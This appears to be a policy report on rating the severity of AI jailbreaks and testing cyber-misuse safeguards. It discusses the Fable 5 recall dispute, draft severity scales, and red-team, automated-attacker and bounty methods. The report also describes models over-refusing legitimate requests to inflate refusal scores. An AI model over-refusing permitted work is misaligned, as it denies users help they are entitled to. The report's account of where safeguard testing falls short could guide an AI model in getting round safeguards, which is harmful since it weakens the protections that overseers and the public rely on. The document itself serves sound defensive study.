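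The word "universal" is also vague. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses it for added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields such as hacking and chemical weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic uses it for a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Neither definition specifies a number of requests or a success rate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Anthropic and its partners want to agree on a standard definition.

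A jailbreak can also work for a single answer but fail over a long task. CNAS uses "depth" to describe whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or extended work by an agent. Depth matters a lot in cybersecurity because serious attacks take many turns. But attackers may be able to extend a shallow jailbreak to longer tasks. CNAS notes that before Fable 5's launch, AISI extended one from single exchanges to agentic work within days. Anthropic evidently didn't regard that jailbreak as universal, since it said after the launch that no tester had found a universal one.

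### The draft severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security industry uses to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. It has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

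Raters score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What the rater asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools or models can do the same | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
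| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain if its output would help even a professional hacker. A technique that takes an expert prompter two weeks to get working and then produces a superb exploit would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

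Unreliable output lowers the attacker's capability gain. If a jailbroken model reports fifty vulnerabilities and only three are real, picking out those three takes the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

Raters score capability gain first. If it is zero, they stop and record the finding as CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Otherwise they add the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level.

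Adding scores can produce levels that are each several times worse than the last if the points work like logarithms, so that adding points multiplies the harm. Suppose each extra point on any axis triples the expected harm. Two extra points then mean nine times the harm, whether they come from the same axis or from two different ones. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and a point of breadth probably doesn't have the same effect as a point of discoverability.

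Raters can raise the provisional level if they think the calculation understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when a single output is alarming enough to require a response by itself, when nobody can fix the problem soon, or when the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with another that hasn't been fixed.

The one-way rule suits a scale that companies will apply to their own products. A company can nearly always find a reason why an awkward result overstates the danger, for example that its monitoring would have caught the attacker anyway. If it could subtract a level for such reasons, its low ratings would mean very little. The rule also takes into account that overrating a jailbreak wastes engineers' time and may lead to extra blocks on honest users, while underrating one may leave a dangerous technique in use. However, the rule prevents reductions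 only at the last step. A company that wants a lower level can still argue for lower scores on the axes, and a score of zero for capability gain settles the rating by itself.

### The same output at different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with three imagined jailbreaks that each lead a model to find the Log4Shell flaw. Two take place in December 2021 and count as severe. The third takes place today, when the capability gain is zero, so it is rated CJS-0 even though the model does essentially the same thing. A severity level therefore needs a date, and an old one may be badly wrong.

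A jailbreak's severity level can also become too low over time. A confidential technique scores zero for discoverability, but if it leaks, that score jumps to the maximum, even if the developer has changed nothing. A team that rated a jailbreak low-severity because only one trusted researcher knew about it would have to rescore it the day it appeared on a public forum, and might then have little time to fix it.

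This also gives researchers an incentive to publish a jailbreak rather than report it privately, because publishing it raises its score. If companies use the score to decide what to fix first, they will give privately reported jailbreaks lower priority. Companies could avoid this by also scoring each private report as if the jailbreak had already leaked.

### Release, recall and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, their report showed that the model had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them.

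Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House on Thursday. The administration then spent a frantic day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report that relies on anonymous officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, joined tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, so it had some financial reason not to cause trouble for Anthropic. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to a request from the administration for feedback.

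At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control directive restricting access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Export controls limit who may receive sensitive US technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. According to CNAS, the government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model.

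On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The less protected model therefore returned first, to known users, which would make sense if officials were mainly worried about who could reach the underlying abilities. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day with a new classifier.

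### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that an attacker could get everything in the report elsewhere. It said that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model from October 2025. If Haiku could write the demonstration, it was almost certainly simple.

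On this account, the Amazon researchers had found a minor jailbreak. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case for Fable 5's safeguards and said the technique had allowed only routine defensive work. It also classed every other jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

Anthropic also objected to the suspension in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the evening the order arrived. The company said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak, and that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models because of them would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules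 and a technical basis.

The argument about recalls is strong if the jailbreak was minor. AISI had jailbroken every system it tested up to October 2025, so a rule against releasing models with known jailbreaks would prevent all model releases.

The evidence that the jailbreak was minor is good but incomplete. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the weaker models needed or whether its staff gave them hints. Anthropic knew where the flaws were by the time it ran these tests, and a flaw is much easier to find when someone points to the right part of the program. In its June statement, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass, which is the relevant comparison for an ordinary user. In its later post, Anthropic makes the broader claim about the exploit code but doesn't say whether the other models' safeguards were on. That omission matters less for Kimi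 K2.7, because its maker, Moonshot AI, has generally released its K2 models with open weights, and attackers can run open-weight models without a company's classifiers.

A more serious gap is that Anthropic compared the results in the report, which depend partly on the software the Amazon researchers chose to examine. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. If a technique gets it to search for vulnerabilities, someone might use that technique on another program to find a much harder flaw that Haiku and Kimi would miss. Tests on the original flaws can't rule this out. A direct test would apply the technique to programs whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find, and count how many of those flaws Fable 5 reports. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but it describes no test of this kind.

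Anthropic's descriptions of the report also changed. On 12 June it mentioned only a small number of "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It first mentioned the exploit code in its post of 30 June. Anthropic had only hours to prepare the first statement, so the omission may be innocent. But exploit development falls in the high-risk dual-use category, which Fable 5 should block for every ordinary user. The jailbreak therefore went beyond the safety margin, judged by the type of activity. Calling it minor depends on the claim that this exploit gave no uplift.

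### The government's case

Officials said more about the source of the warning and Anthropic's reaction than about what the jailbreak could do. CNAS quotes the administration describing the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's view that the company's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. CNAS also says the directive came when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

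If so, the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic was defending a judgement about how serious the jailbreak was, while the official was complaining about how the company had behaved. A company can be right that a jailbreak is minor and still respond badly to a government that doesn't yet know this.

CNAS also says the reports that reached officials were about researchers at Amazon "and several other companies", whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Several independent discoveries would have been more worrying than one because they would suggest that attackers could also find the technique easily, which could by itself move a jailbreak from the bottom of the discoverability axis towards the top.

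It was arguably reasonable to act before anyone knew how serious the jailbreak was. Fable 5 was three days old, it shared a model with the most capable hacking system then available, and nobody outside had had time to test how broadly the technique worked. If it had worked broadly, an attacker could have collected a stock of unknown vulnerabilities in a few days and would still have had them after the model was withdrawn.

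But this argument would apply to almost any jailbreak of a new model, so a government that accepts it needs a quick way to decide which ones justify a shutdown. The US government had no published procedure for this in June. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on other companies' models and then match the response to the risk. Responses range from a patch, to limiting access to verified users, to ending public access, which happened with Fable 5 while the severity was still in dispute.

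### What rests on Anthropic's word

Officials have confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, and the reporting on the calls and on Jassy's warning comes from the government's side. The public has only Anthropic's account of most of the technical facts, including the vulnerabilities, the tests on weaker models and the new classifier's performance. Resilient Cyber mentions that the security researcher Katie Moussouris talked on a podcast about reviewing parts of the Amazon report, so at least one outsider seems to have seen some of it.

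The verdict from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, also comes from Anthropic. Summarising a private conversation, the company wrote that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, but Infosecurity Magazine then reported that CAISI had described the safeguards that way. Resilient Cyber went further and wrote that CAISI had independently verified the classifier's 99% success rate, though Anthropic hadn't said that it did.

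The summary may well be accurate. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls and then lifted them, so misreporting CAISI's opinion would have been very unwise and easy to contradict. But the lifting of the controls doesn't confirm the summary, because Anthropic made several commitments to the government at the same time, and those may have influenced the decision as much as the tests did. If CAISI did find even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong, the technical case for the recall looks weak in hindsight.

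The 99% figure also covers only the specific technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic adds that in the few cases the classifier misses, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases or say how much they varied. A classifier trained on a known technique should do very well against that technique. An attacker who learned that the technique no longer worked would change it, and the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier detects changed versions.

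By Anthropic's own reasoning, the fix prevented little harm because the technique had given attackers nothing new. The fix also blocked more programmers who meant no harm, which the company accepted mainly to settle a dispute. If an agreed severity scale had led both sides to the same low rating, those users might not have been blocked.

### Whether the scale would have settled it

If one accepts Anthropic's tests, other models could do the same things as those described in the Amazon report. The capability gain is then zero, which ends the scoring and gives a result of CJS-0.

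If a government rater thinks the technique might have found harder flaws and gives it one point for capability gain, the other axes start to count. The technique found several vulnerabilities, so it has some breadth, and it may have been easy to use. Discoverability would be low if only Amazon knew the technique, and much higher if several companies had found it independently. That one point could raise the final level well above zero, so the scale is most sensitive where the two sides disagreed in June.

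It would still have helped a little. The officials and the company would have had to say which axis they disagreed about, rather than argue over whether the jailbreak was "narrow", and both might have noticed that a test on harder flaws could settle the disagreement.

CJS raters may also disagree simply because they have to guess how widely a technique generalises and how easily a stranger would find it. The experts who rated proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues often chose different levels, even though they had the code. Anthropic's draft reports no trial in which separate teams scored the same jailbreaks.

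### Choosing the baseline

Capability gain means the same as uplift, so measuring it requires an agreed list of what attackers already have. Anthropic mentions scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which includes other companies' AI models. As with Anthropic's rule on finding vulnerabilities, it isn't clear whether raters should take those models' own safeguards into account.

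If raters count what attackers can already get through known jailbreaks, the scale can understate how serious a jailbreak is. Suppose two equally capable models from different companies each have a public jailbreak that unlocks everything. A rater assessing either jailbreak would note that attackers can already get the same help from the other model, and would score the capability gain as zero. Both jailbreaks would count as "informational", though together they had given attackers an ability nobody had the month before. Raters could avoid this by comparing each jailbreak with what attackers could do if neither model had been broken.

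0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes an older scale that largely avoids the baseline problem by leaving out uplift. 0DIN, which pays bounties for flaws in generative AI, calculates a score from 0 to 10. The score gives 30% weight each to the technique's flexibility across subjects and the danger of its output, 25% to the share of tested companies whose models are affected, and 15% to the share of tested models affected.

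This formula gives higher scores to jailbreaks that work on many models. If testers try a technique on ten models from five companies and it works only on Fable 5, the first two parts contribute at most 0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/10 = 0.065. Even with full marks for everything else, the score can't exceed 10 × (0.065 + 0.6) = 6.65. Yet Anthropic and the government had most reason to fear a jailbreak that works only on the most capable model and unlocks what no other model can do. 0DIN's formula is easier to apply consistently, since anyone can count affected models. But it is better suited to a bounty programme that covers many companies than to a decision about recalling one model.

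### What a total can hide

If the scores on the four axes are added together, a jailbreak with a very high score on one axis can still have a low total. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A small, skilled group discovers a technique that gets a model to find a zero-day vulnerability in a single widely used program, and tells nobody. The technique might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, a total of 5 out of 16. A public prompt that saves novices a little time on a wide range of tasks might score 1 for capability gain and 4 on each of the other axes, a total of 13.

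The public prompt could conceivably do more damage overall, since thousands of small crimes add up. But a government worried about its power grid would want to hear about the secret technique first. Anthropic's draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software as a reason to raise the level, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable. The formula therefore misses some of the worst cases, and the draft relies on human judgement to catch them, usually that of someone who works for the company whose model has failed.

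CNAS also proposes four axes: universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the unblocked content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). It doesn't add them up, so officials would have to weigh the four findings together. This is slower and less consistent than using a formula, but a severe finding on one axis would stay visible. Anthropic could get much of the same benefit by always publishing its four scores beside the level, as the security industry does with CVSS component ratings.

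The history of CVSS shows the limits of relying on a single score. For years, US agencies had to fix flaws in order of their CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing flaws by severity alone was about as effective as choosing at random, because the score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach it. The US cyber agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a decision procedure that accounts for such facts. The industry also developed a separate score that estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

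The CJS scale has no axis for actual use either. Anthropic's most severe class includes jailbreaks that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage, and the company promises to start deploying protections as soon as it confirms one. For lesser cases, evidence of use would help a lot in judging severity, and an AI developer is better placed to collect it than most software makers. A jailbreak of Fable 5 passes through Anthropic's own systems, and Anthropic keeps the traffic for 30 days, whereas attackers exploit a web server flaw on other people's machines.

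Resilient Cyber also wants the score to reflect where a model is deployed. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Scoring by deployment suits businesses that fear someone will hijack their own AI products. It matters less for the problem Anthropic's scale addresses, where the attacker is the customer and chooses which tools to connect to the model.

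### Who should do the scoring

Anthropic designed the scale, sells the model and would score many of the jailbreaks. In June, a high rating would have supported the government's decision to take Anthropic's main product off the market. Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scoring systems, and says it raises the same credibility questions.

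Outside testers already complain about this. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, which Gleave co-wrote, draws on experience at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. According to the article, AI companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the findings are, set the timetable for fixes themselves and don't guarantee that they will act. A published scale would make it easier for a researcher to contest a low rating, because the company would have to explain each score.

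Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent standards body, and suggests OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The essay's author is a founding member of that project and acknowledges the bias. The project's founders also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

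CNAS would give the job to CAISI and the National Security Agency. Neither has a product to protect, and both could test a jailbreak on several companies' models, as a fair baseline requires. But in a case like June's, the government would be judging the severity of a jailbreak it had already acted on. Whoever owns the scale, a rating would be more convincing if a second team had reproduced the jailbreak and rated it without seeing the first team's rating.

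The industry has since moved towards a shared system for rating jailbreaks. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. Under a shared system, a rival company could check Anthropic's ratings and would have less reason than Anthropic to make them low. However, all the Forum's members have an interest in not having their models recalled.

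## How institutes, red teams and bounties test safeguards

A severity scale can rate only jailbreaks that somebody has found and reported. Government institutes, private red teams, automated attackers and members of the public all look for them, and a safeguard that holds against one group may fail against another. Test results also depend on what testers ask the model for, how much of the system they can see, how they grade the answers and when they stop, so a report of "no universal jailbreak found" means very little without those details.

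### From a policy to a judgement

In February 2025, AISI's safeguards team set out a five-step procedure for developers in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, with a template of questions to answer. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises the steps.

The developer starts by stating what its safeguards must achieve. Companies usually write their policies as rules for users, such as a ban on using the model for malicious cyberattacks. AISI suggests turning each rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent the banned use. The developer should also state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them. Stopping a teenager with one account is much easier than stopping a criminal group with a hundred stolen accounts, so testing safeguards against the teenager reveals little about whether they would stop the group.

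For Astra, OpenAI considers both well-resourced attackers and smaller operations, and works through three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit against widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Anthropic aims to make any remaining universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 so slow and costly to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Checking this requires measuring both how long an attacker needs to find a jailbreak and how long Anthropic needs to notice, but red teams usually measure only the first.

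Next, the developer lists its safeguards. AISI distinguishes system safeguards, which stop people who can use the model from getting harmful help, from access safeguards, which keep attackers away from the model. It adds maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective over time. AISI leaves out protection against theft of the model, which is a separate subject.

The third step is gathering evidence, for example from red-team exercises, existing sets of harmful requests or automated attacks. These can target the whole stack or one component. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Having them gather it is considerably more independent, because a reviewer can spot a mistake in a test but can't easily find out which tests the developer decided not to run.

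People keep inventing jailbreaks, so the developer also needs a plan for retesting safeguards after release. Its policy on what to block may have changed by then. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's safeguards to block the same risky dual-use exchanges as Fable 5's, but the newer model allows some vulnerability discovery. A tester who reused the old requests unchanged might record permitted answers as failures.

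Finally, the developer uses the evidence and the plan to argue that its safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. AISI recommends having outsiders critique this argument and publishing it, with redactions if necessary. Safety engineers call such an argument a safety case, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduced a worked example in May 2025.

The order of the steps matters because a developer that sees its results before writing down the requirement can always choose a requirement that the results satisfy.

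### Who writes the harmful requests

Developers often supply the test requests, since they know their own policies best. When AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in 2026, it used malicious queries that OpenAI had provided. That makes a failure hard to dispute, because OpenAI can't say its policy allowed the answer. But a developer may have built its safeguards with the same kinds of request in mind, in which case its list leaves out the kinds it overlooked when building them. For some of the biology tests of GPT-5.5, experts wrote the grading criteria and matched them to OpenAI's list of risks, which probably helps a little.

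A model's score can depend on where the test requests come from. OpenAI uses two sets of requests to test how well its models' own refusals follow its cyber policy. One comes from real conversations, with identifying details removed. The other is synthetic and covers kinds of misuse that rarely turn up in real use. GPT-5.5 followed the policy in 92.8% of the real cases, down from 96.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, but in 97.5% of the synthetic cases, up from 97.3%. Both sets consist of deliberately difficult cases, so neither score describes ordinary use.

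A short list of requests can also miss gaps. The AI Security Institute reports that safeguards sometimes cover a category of misuse unevenly, so that a model answers some malicious requests without a jailbreak. If a system answers 5% of the requests it should block, a test of 20 of these requests chosen at random has a 36% chance of missing the problem.

### What the testers can see

Testers often see more than an ordinary attacker, who sees either an answer or a block. For Astra, OpenAI gave private red teams what it calls grey-box access, which included knowing which stage of the safeguard stack had blocked them. Much of OpenAI's internal testing also used the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the company's internal safeguard policies.

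OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) is the fullest public account of such access, though it concerns biology. It describes how AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, including those of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy, and its safety monitors' chain of thought. It also switched off some safeguards so that AISI could test the others separately.

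AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to retrain classifiers. Others revealed errors in how OpenAI had configured its products that let harmful material through without triggering any check. Testing the classifiers alone would not have found those errors.

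Deep access partly makes up for a tester's shortage of time. Criminals are numerous and can spend months on a jailbreak, whereas an institute may have a few people and a few weeks. A tester who can see why an attack failed wastes less effort on the next one. But the hours a tester with this access needs are a poor estimate of the hours an attacker would need. OpenAI says AISI found some failures that would have been much harder for malicious users to reach without AISI's access and expertise.

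OpenAI also turned off account bans for AISI. Towards the end of the rapid rounds, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably allow it to detect and eventually ban a real attacker who tried this. That inference is reasonable, but the test did not check it directly. A more direct test would leave the bans on, let the red team open new accounts, and count how many it used up.

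In its part of the 2025 collaboration, CAISI looked for ways an outsider could take over another user's ChatGPT Agent session. It found two vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to attackers, then made them work as part of a longer attack that succeeded about half the time. The attack could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. These findings are evidence about product security, not about how well OpenAI prevents misuse by its own customers.

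### Single questions and long tasks

The easiest test is to send one harmful request and look at the reply. An outside partner of Anthropic's did this with Fable 5, asking for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests, even when the partner used 30 public jailbreak techniques. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards against harmful cyber requests more robust than those of any other model it had tested. This is good evidence that the safeguards stop an attacker who tries a public jailbreak once, but weak evidence that they stop a skilled attacker who keeps trying.

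Anthropic tested its safeguards against a persistent automated attacker, which had 400 turns to get help with a short offensive task and could restart or backtrack whenever it was blocked. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic says they don't represent real cyber use. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreaks of its production system on more complex and realistic tasks by the time of the launch.

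Tests on short questions don't establish how well safeguards will work on long tasks. Long tasks may be harder to jailbreak because classifiers get more chances to detect misuse, but an attacker can also divide them into steps that look harmless. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked both on single queries and in extended work by an agent.

### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade a safeguard test is to record whether the model refused. The AI Security Institute warns that compliance alone may not indicate risk, because the answer may be inaccurate or a novice may be unable to use it. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer can also make the answer worse.

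OpenAI's procedure for Astra had two parts. Graders first used OpenAI's policies to assess how much disallowed behaviour a jailbreak unlocked. If it unlocked some, they measured how much ability the model lost while jailbroken. For cyber jailbreaks, they screened with a small part of ExploitBench, then ran the full benchmark.

ExploitBench is convenient because software, rather than a person, can check the results. For each of 41 known flaws in the V8 engine, the grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. Astra scored 100% in capability tests, so any loss of ability would be easy to see. But the screening could miss a jailbreak that unlocked only ransomware writing, because such a jailbreak might do badly on a test of browser exploits.

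Many other tests have no such automatic check, and evaluators often use a language model to grade them. These graders can also be wrong, and in 2025 AISI published a statistical framework for assessing their reliability.

A model can also raise its refusal score by refusing too many legitimate requests. On OpenAI's fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, the small model GPT-6 Luna resisted 87.5% of attacks, while the more capable GPT-6 Sol resisted 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a broader tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate. Testers can catch this by including harmless requests, as SecureBio did in a biology test of Astra. The model refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

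### Fixed test sets and automated attackers

A fixed set of jailbreak prompts takes little effort to run and gives the same test every time. It is particularly useful for checking that an update hasn't made an old jailbreak work again. OpenAI ran previously known jailbreaks against Astra and found no material regressions, and none of the previously reported cyber jailbreaks produced a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench.

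However, a fixed set contains only attacks that someone has already thought of. Developers train their models on similar attacks, so a high score may show only that the model has learned the style of the test. OpenAI tried to limit this problem in the set on which Astra's own refusals stopped 91.5% of cyber attacks. Attacker models wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI had instructed these attackers to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly. Part of Astra's lead over them therefore comes from how OpenAI built the test.

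Automated attackers can also change their approach during the test based on each reply, and a developer can run thousands of them around the clock. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks found this way to strengthen GPT-5.6's safeguards before release. For Astra, one measured portion of the automated testing used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years of work for a single chip. That estimate counts only the computing needed to run Astra itself, so the total was larger.

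These searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing those protections against adapted attacks when it released the model.

An automated attacker that learns from a grader's scores may learn to score well without getting any useful help. Attackers trained in similar ways may all miss the same approaches, and running them for longer won't fix that. People with different backgrounds are more likely to try something the developer didn't anticipate.

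### Expert red teams

Expert testers have produced the most striking results, though under conditions that vary a great deal:

| System | Testers | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed system, 2024–25 | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
| Unnamed system released six months later | AISI | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak for biological misuse |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | 6 hours | Universal cyber jailbreak |
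| GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI | Often a few hours | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round |
| Claude Fable 5 | AISI | A "brief initial testing window" | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Not given | No cyber jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The rows don't form a ranking, since an hour of testing isn't comparable across different testers and levels of access. The two biology results come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and are no longer current, but they still show how much a determined developer can improve. AISI broke the first system using a weakness that was already public, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to do the same.

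That progress was uneven. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, while others from the same period took specialists many hours to jailbreak. Systems with open weights remained especially easy to attack, because users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query in the test, which makes the result worse for OpenAI than the six hours alone would. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify whether the final version worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

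OpenAI also ran campaigns with external red-teamers, and reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. It doesn't say whether AISI's jailbreak was among them. The repair may well have worked, but there is no public record of a retest confirming it. Developers could avoid this gap by reserving time before release for the same testers to attack the finished system. Testers who needed six hours to break the first version should get at least that long with the finished one.

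Short testing time also limits what one can conclude about Fable 5. AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak on long agentic tasks, but its test was too short to show whether it would have found one. Other outside red teams had found none when the model launched.

Pre-release tests tend to stop when the release date arrives. Tests that estimate an average can use better stopping rules, and AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. It is harder to decide when to end a search for a universal jailbreak, because testers who fail for several days might still succeed on the next. At a minimum, the developer can report how long the testers had and whether they were still making progress when they stopped.

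The private organisations that tested Astra had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and could see which safeguard had stopped them. Their failure to find a serious jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence than the same result from testers without that experience and access. But OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent, or how much a jailbreak had to unlock to meet its criteria. Its account of the testing also doesn't mention a test of Astra's cyber safeguards by AISI or CAISI. AISI ran Zero Energy on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards switched off, so those runs didn't test the safeguards.

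Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block far fewer requests than Fable 5's did, also needs fresh attacks by experienced testers.

### Public bounties

The main advantage of a public bounty programme is that a few hundred strangers will try languages, subjects and ideas that wouldn't occur to a small professional team.

Anthropic's public bounty for Fable 5 drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only for specific tasks. This is a good result, but the testing was probably less thorough than 1,000 hours suggests. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many of the attempts must have been quick or automated. A thousand people who each spend an hour will also mostly repeat one another's early ideas instead of building on what they learn, as one skilled team could over 1,000 hours.

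The participants also seem to have attacked the copy of Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8, which had a different activation probe, so they weren't testing exactly the system Anthropic later released.

The jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found within days of the release was minor by Anthropic's account, so it doesn't contradict the bounty's result. But it suggests that a thousand hours of public testing missed some gaps that were fairly easy to find.

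Bounties may miss some jailbreaks because of incentives. A working jailbreak of a model that can find zero-day vulnerabilities could be worth more to a criminal group than the bounty pays, so people who want to misuse one have little reason to report it. Bounty results are therefore better evidence of what honest researchers can find in their spare time than of what a well-funded attacker can find.

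### Reporting the flaws

By long-standing custom, a researcher who finds a software vulnerability reports it privately to the maker, who gets time to fix it before the details become public. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cyber defence agency, published *From bugs to bypasses*, a post examining how far this approach could apply to AI safeguards.

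Private reporting of software flaws carries over fairly well to jailbreaks, since it gives the developer a chance to act before attackers learn the technique. But jailbreaks are harder to fix. OpenAI took a day to fix the software flaws that CAISI found, while Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a classifier against the Amazon jailbreak. Retraining a classifier also usually leaves some variants of the attack working, whereas changing a few lines of code can remove a software flaw completely.

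Publishing a jailbreak in full may help attackers a lot, and it helps the AI company's customers very little. When a software maker announces a flaw, its customers know to install the patch, but an AI company's customers have nothing to install. A jailbreak can also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. But if nobody publishes anything, outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards are improving. A sensible compromise is to report an attack's effort, breadth and success rate without the technique, and AISI's reports on effort take roughly this form.

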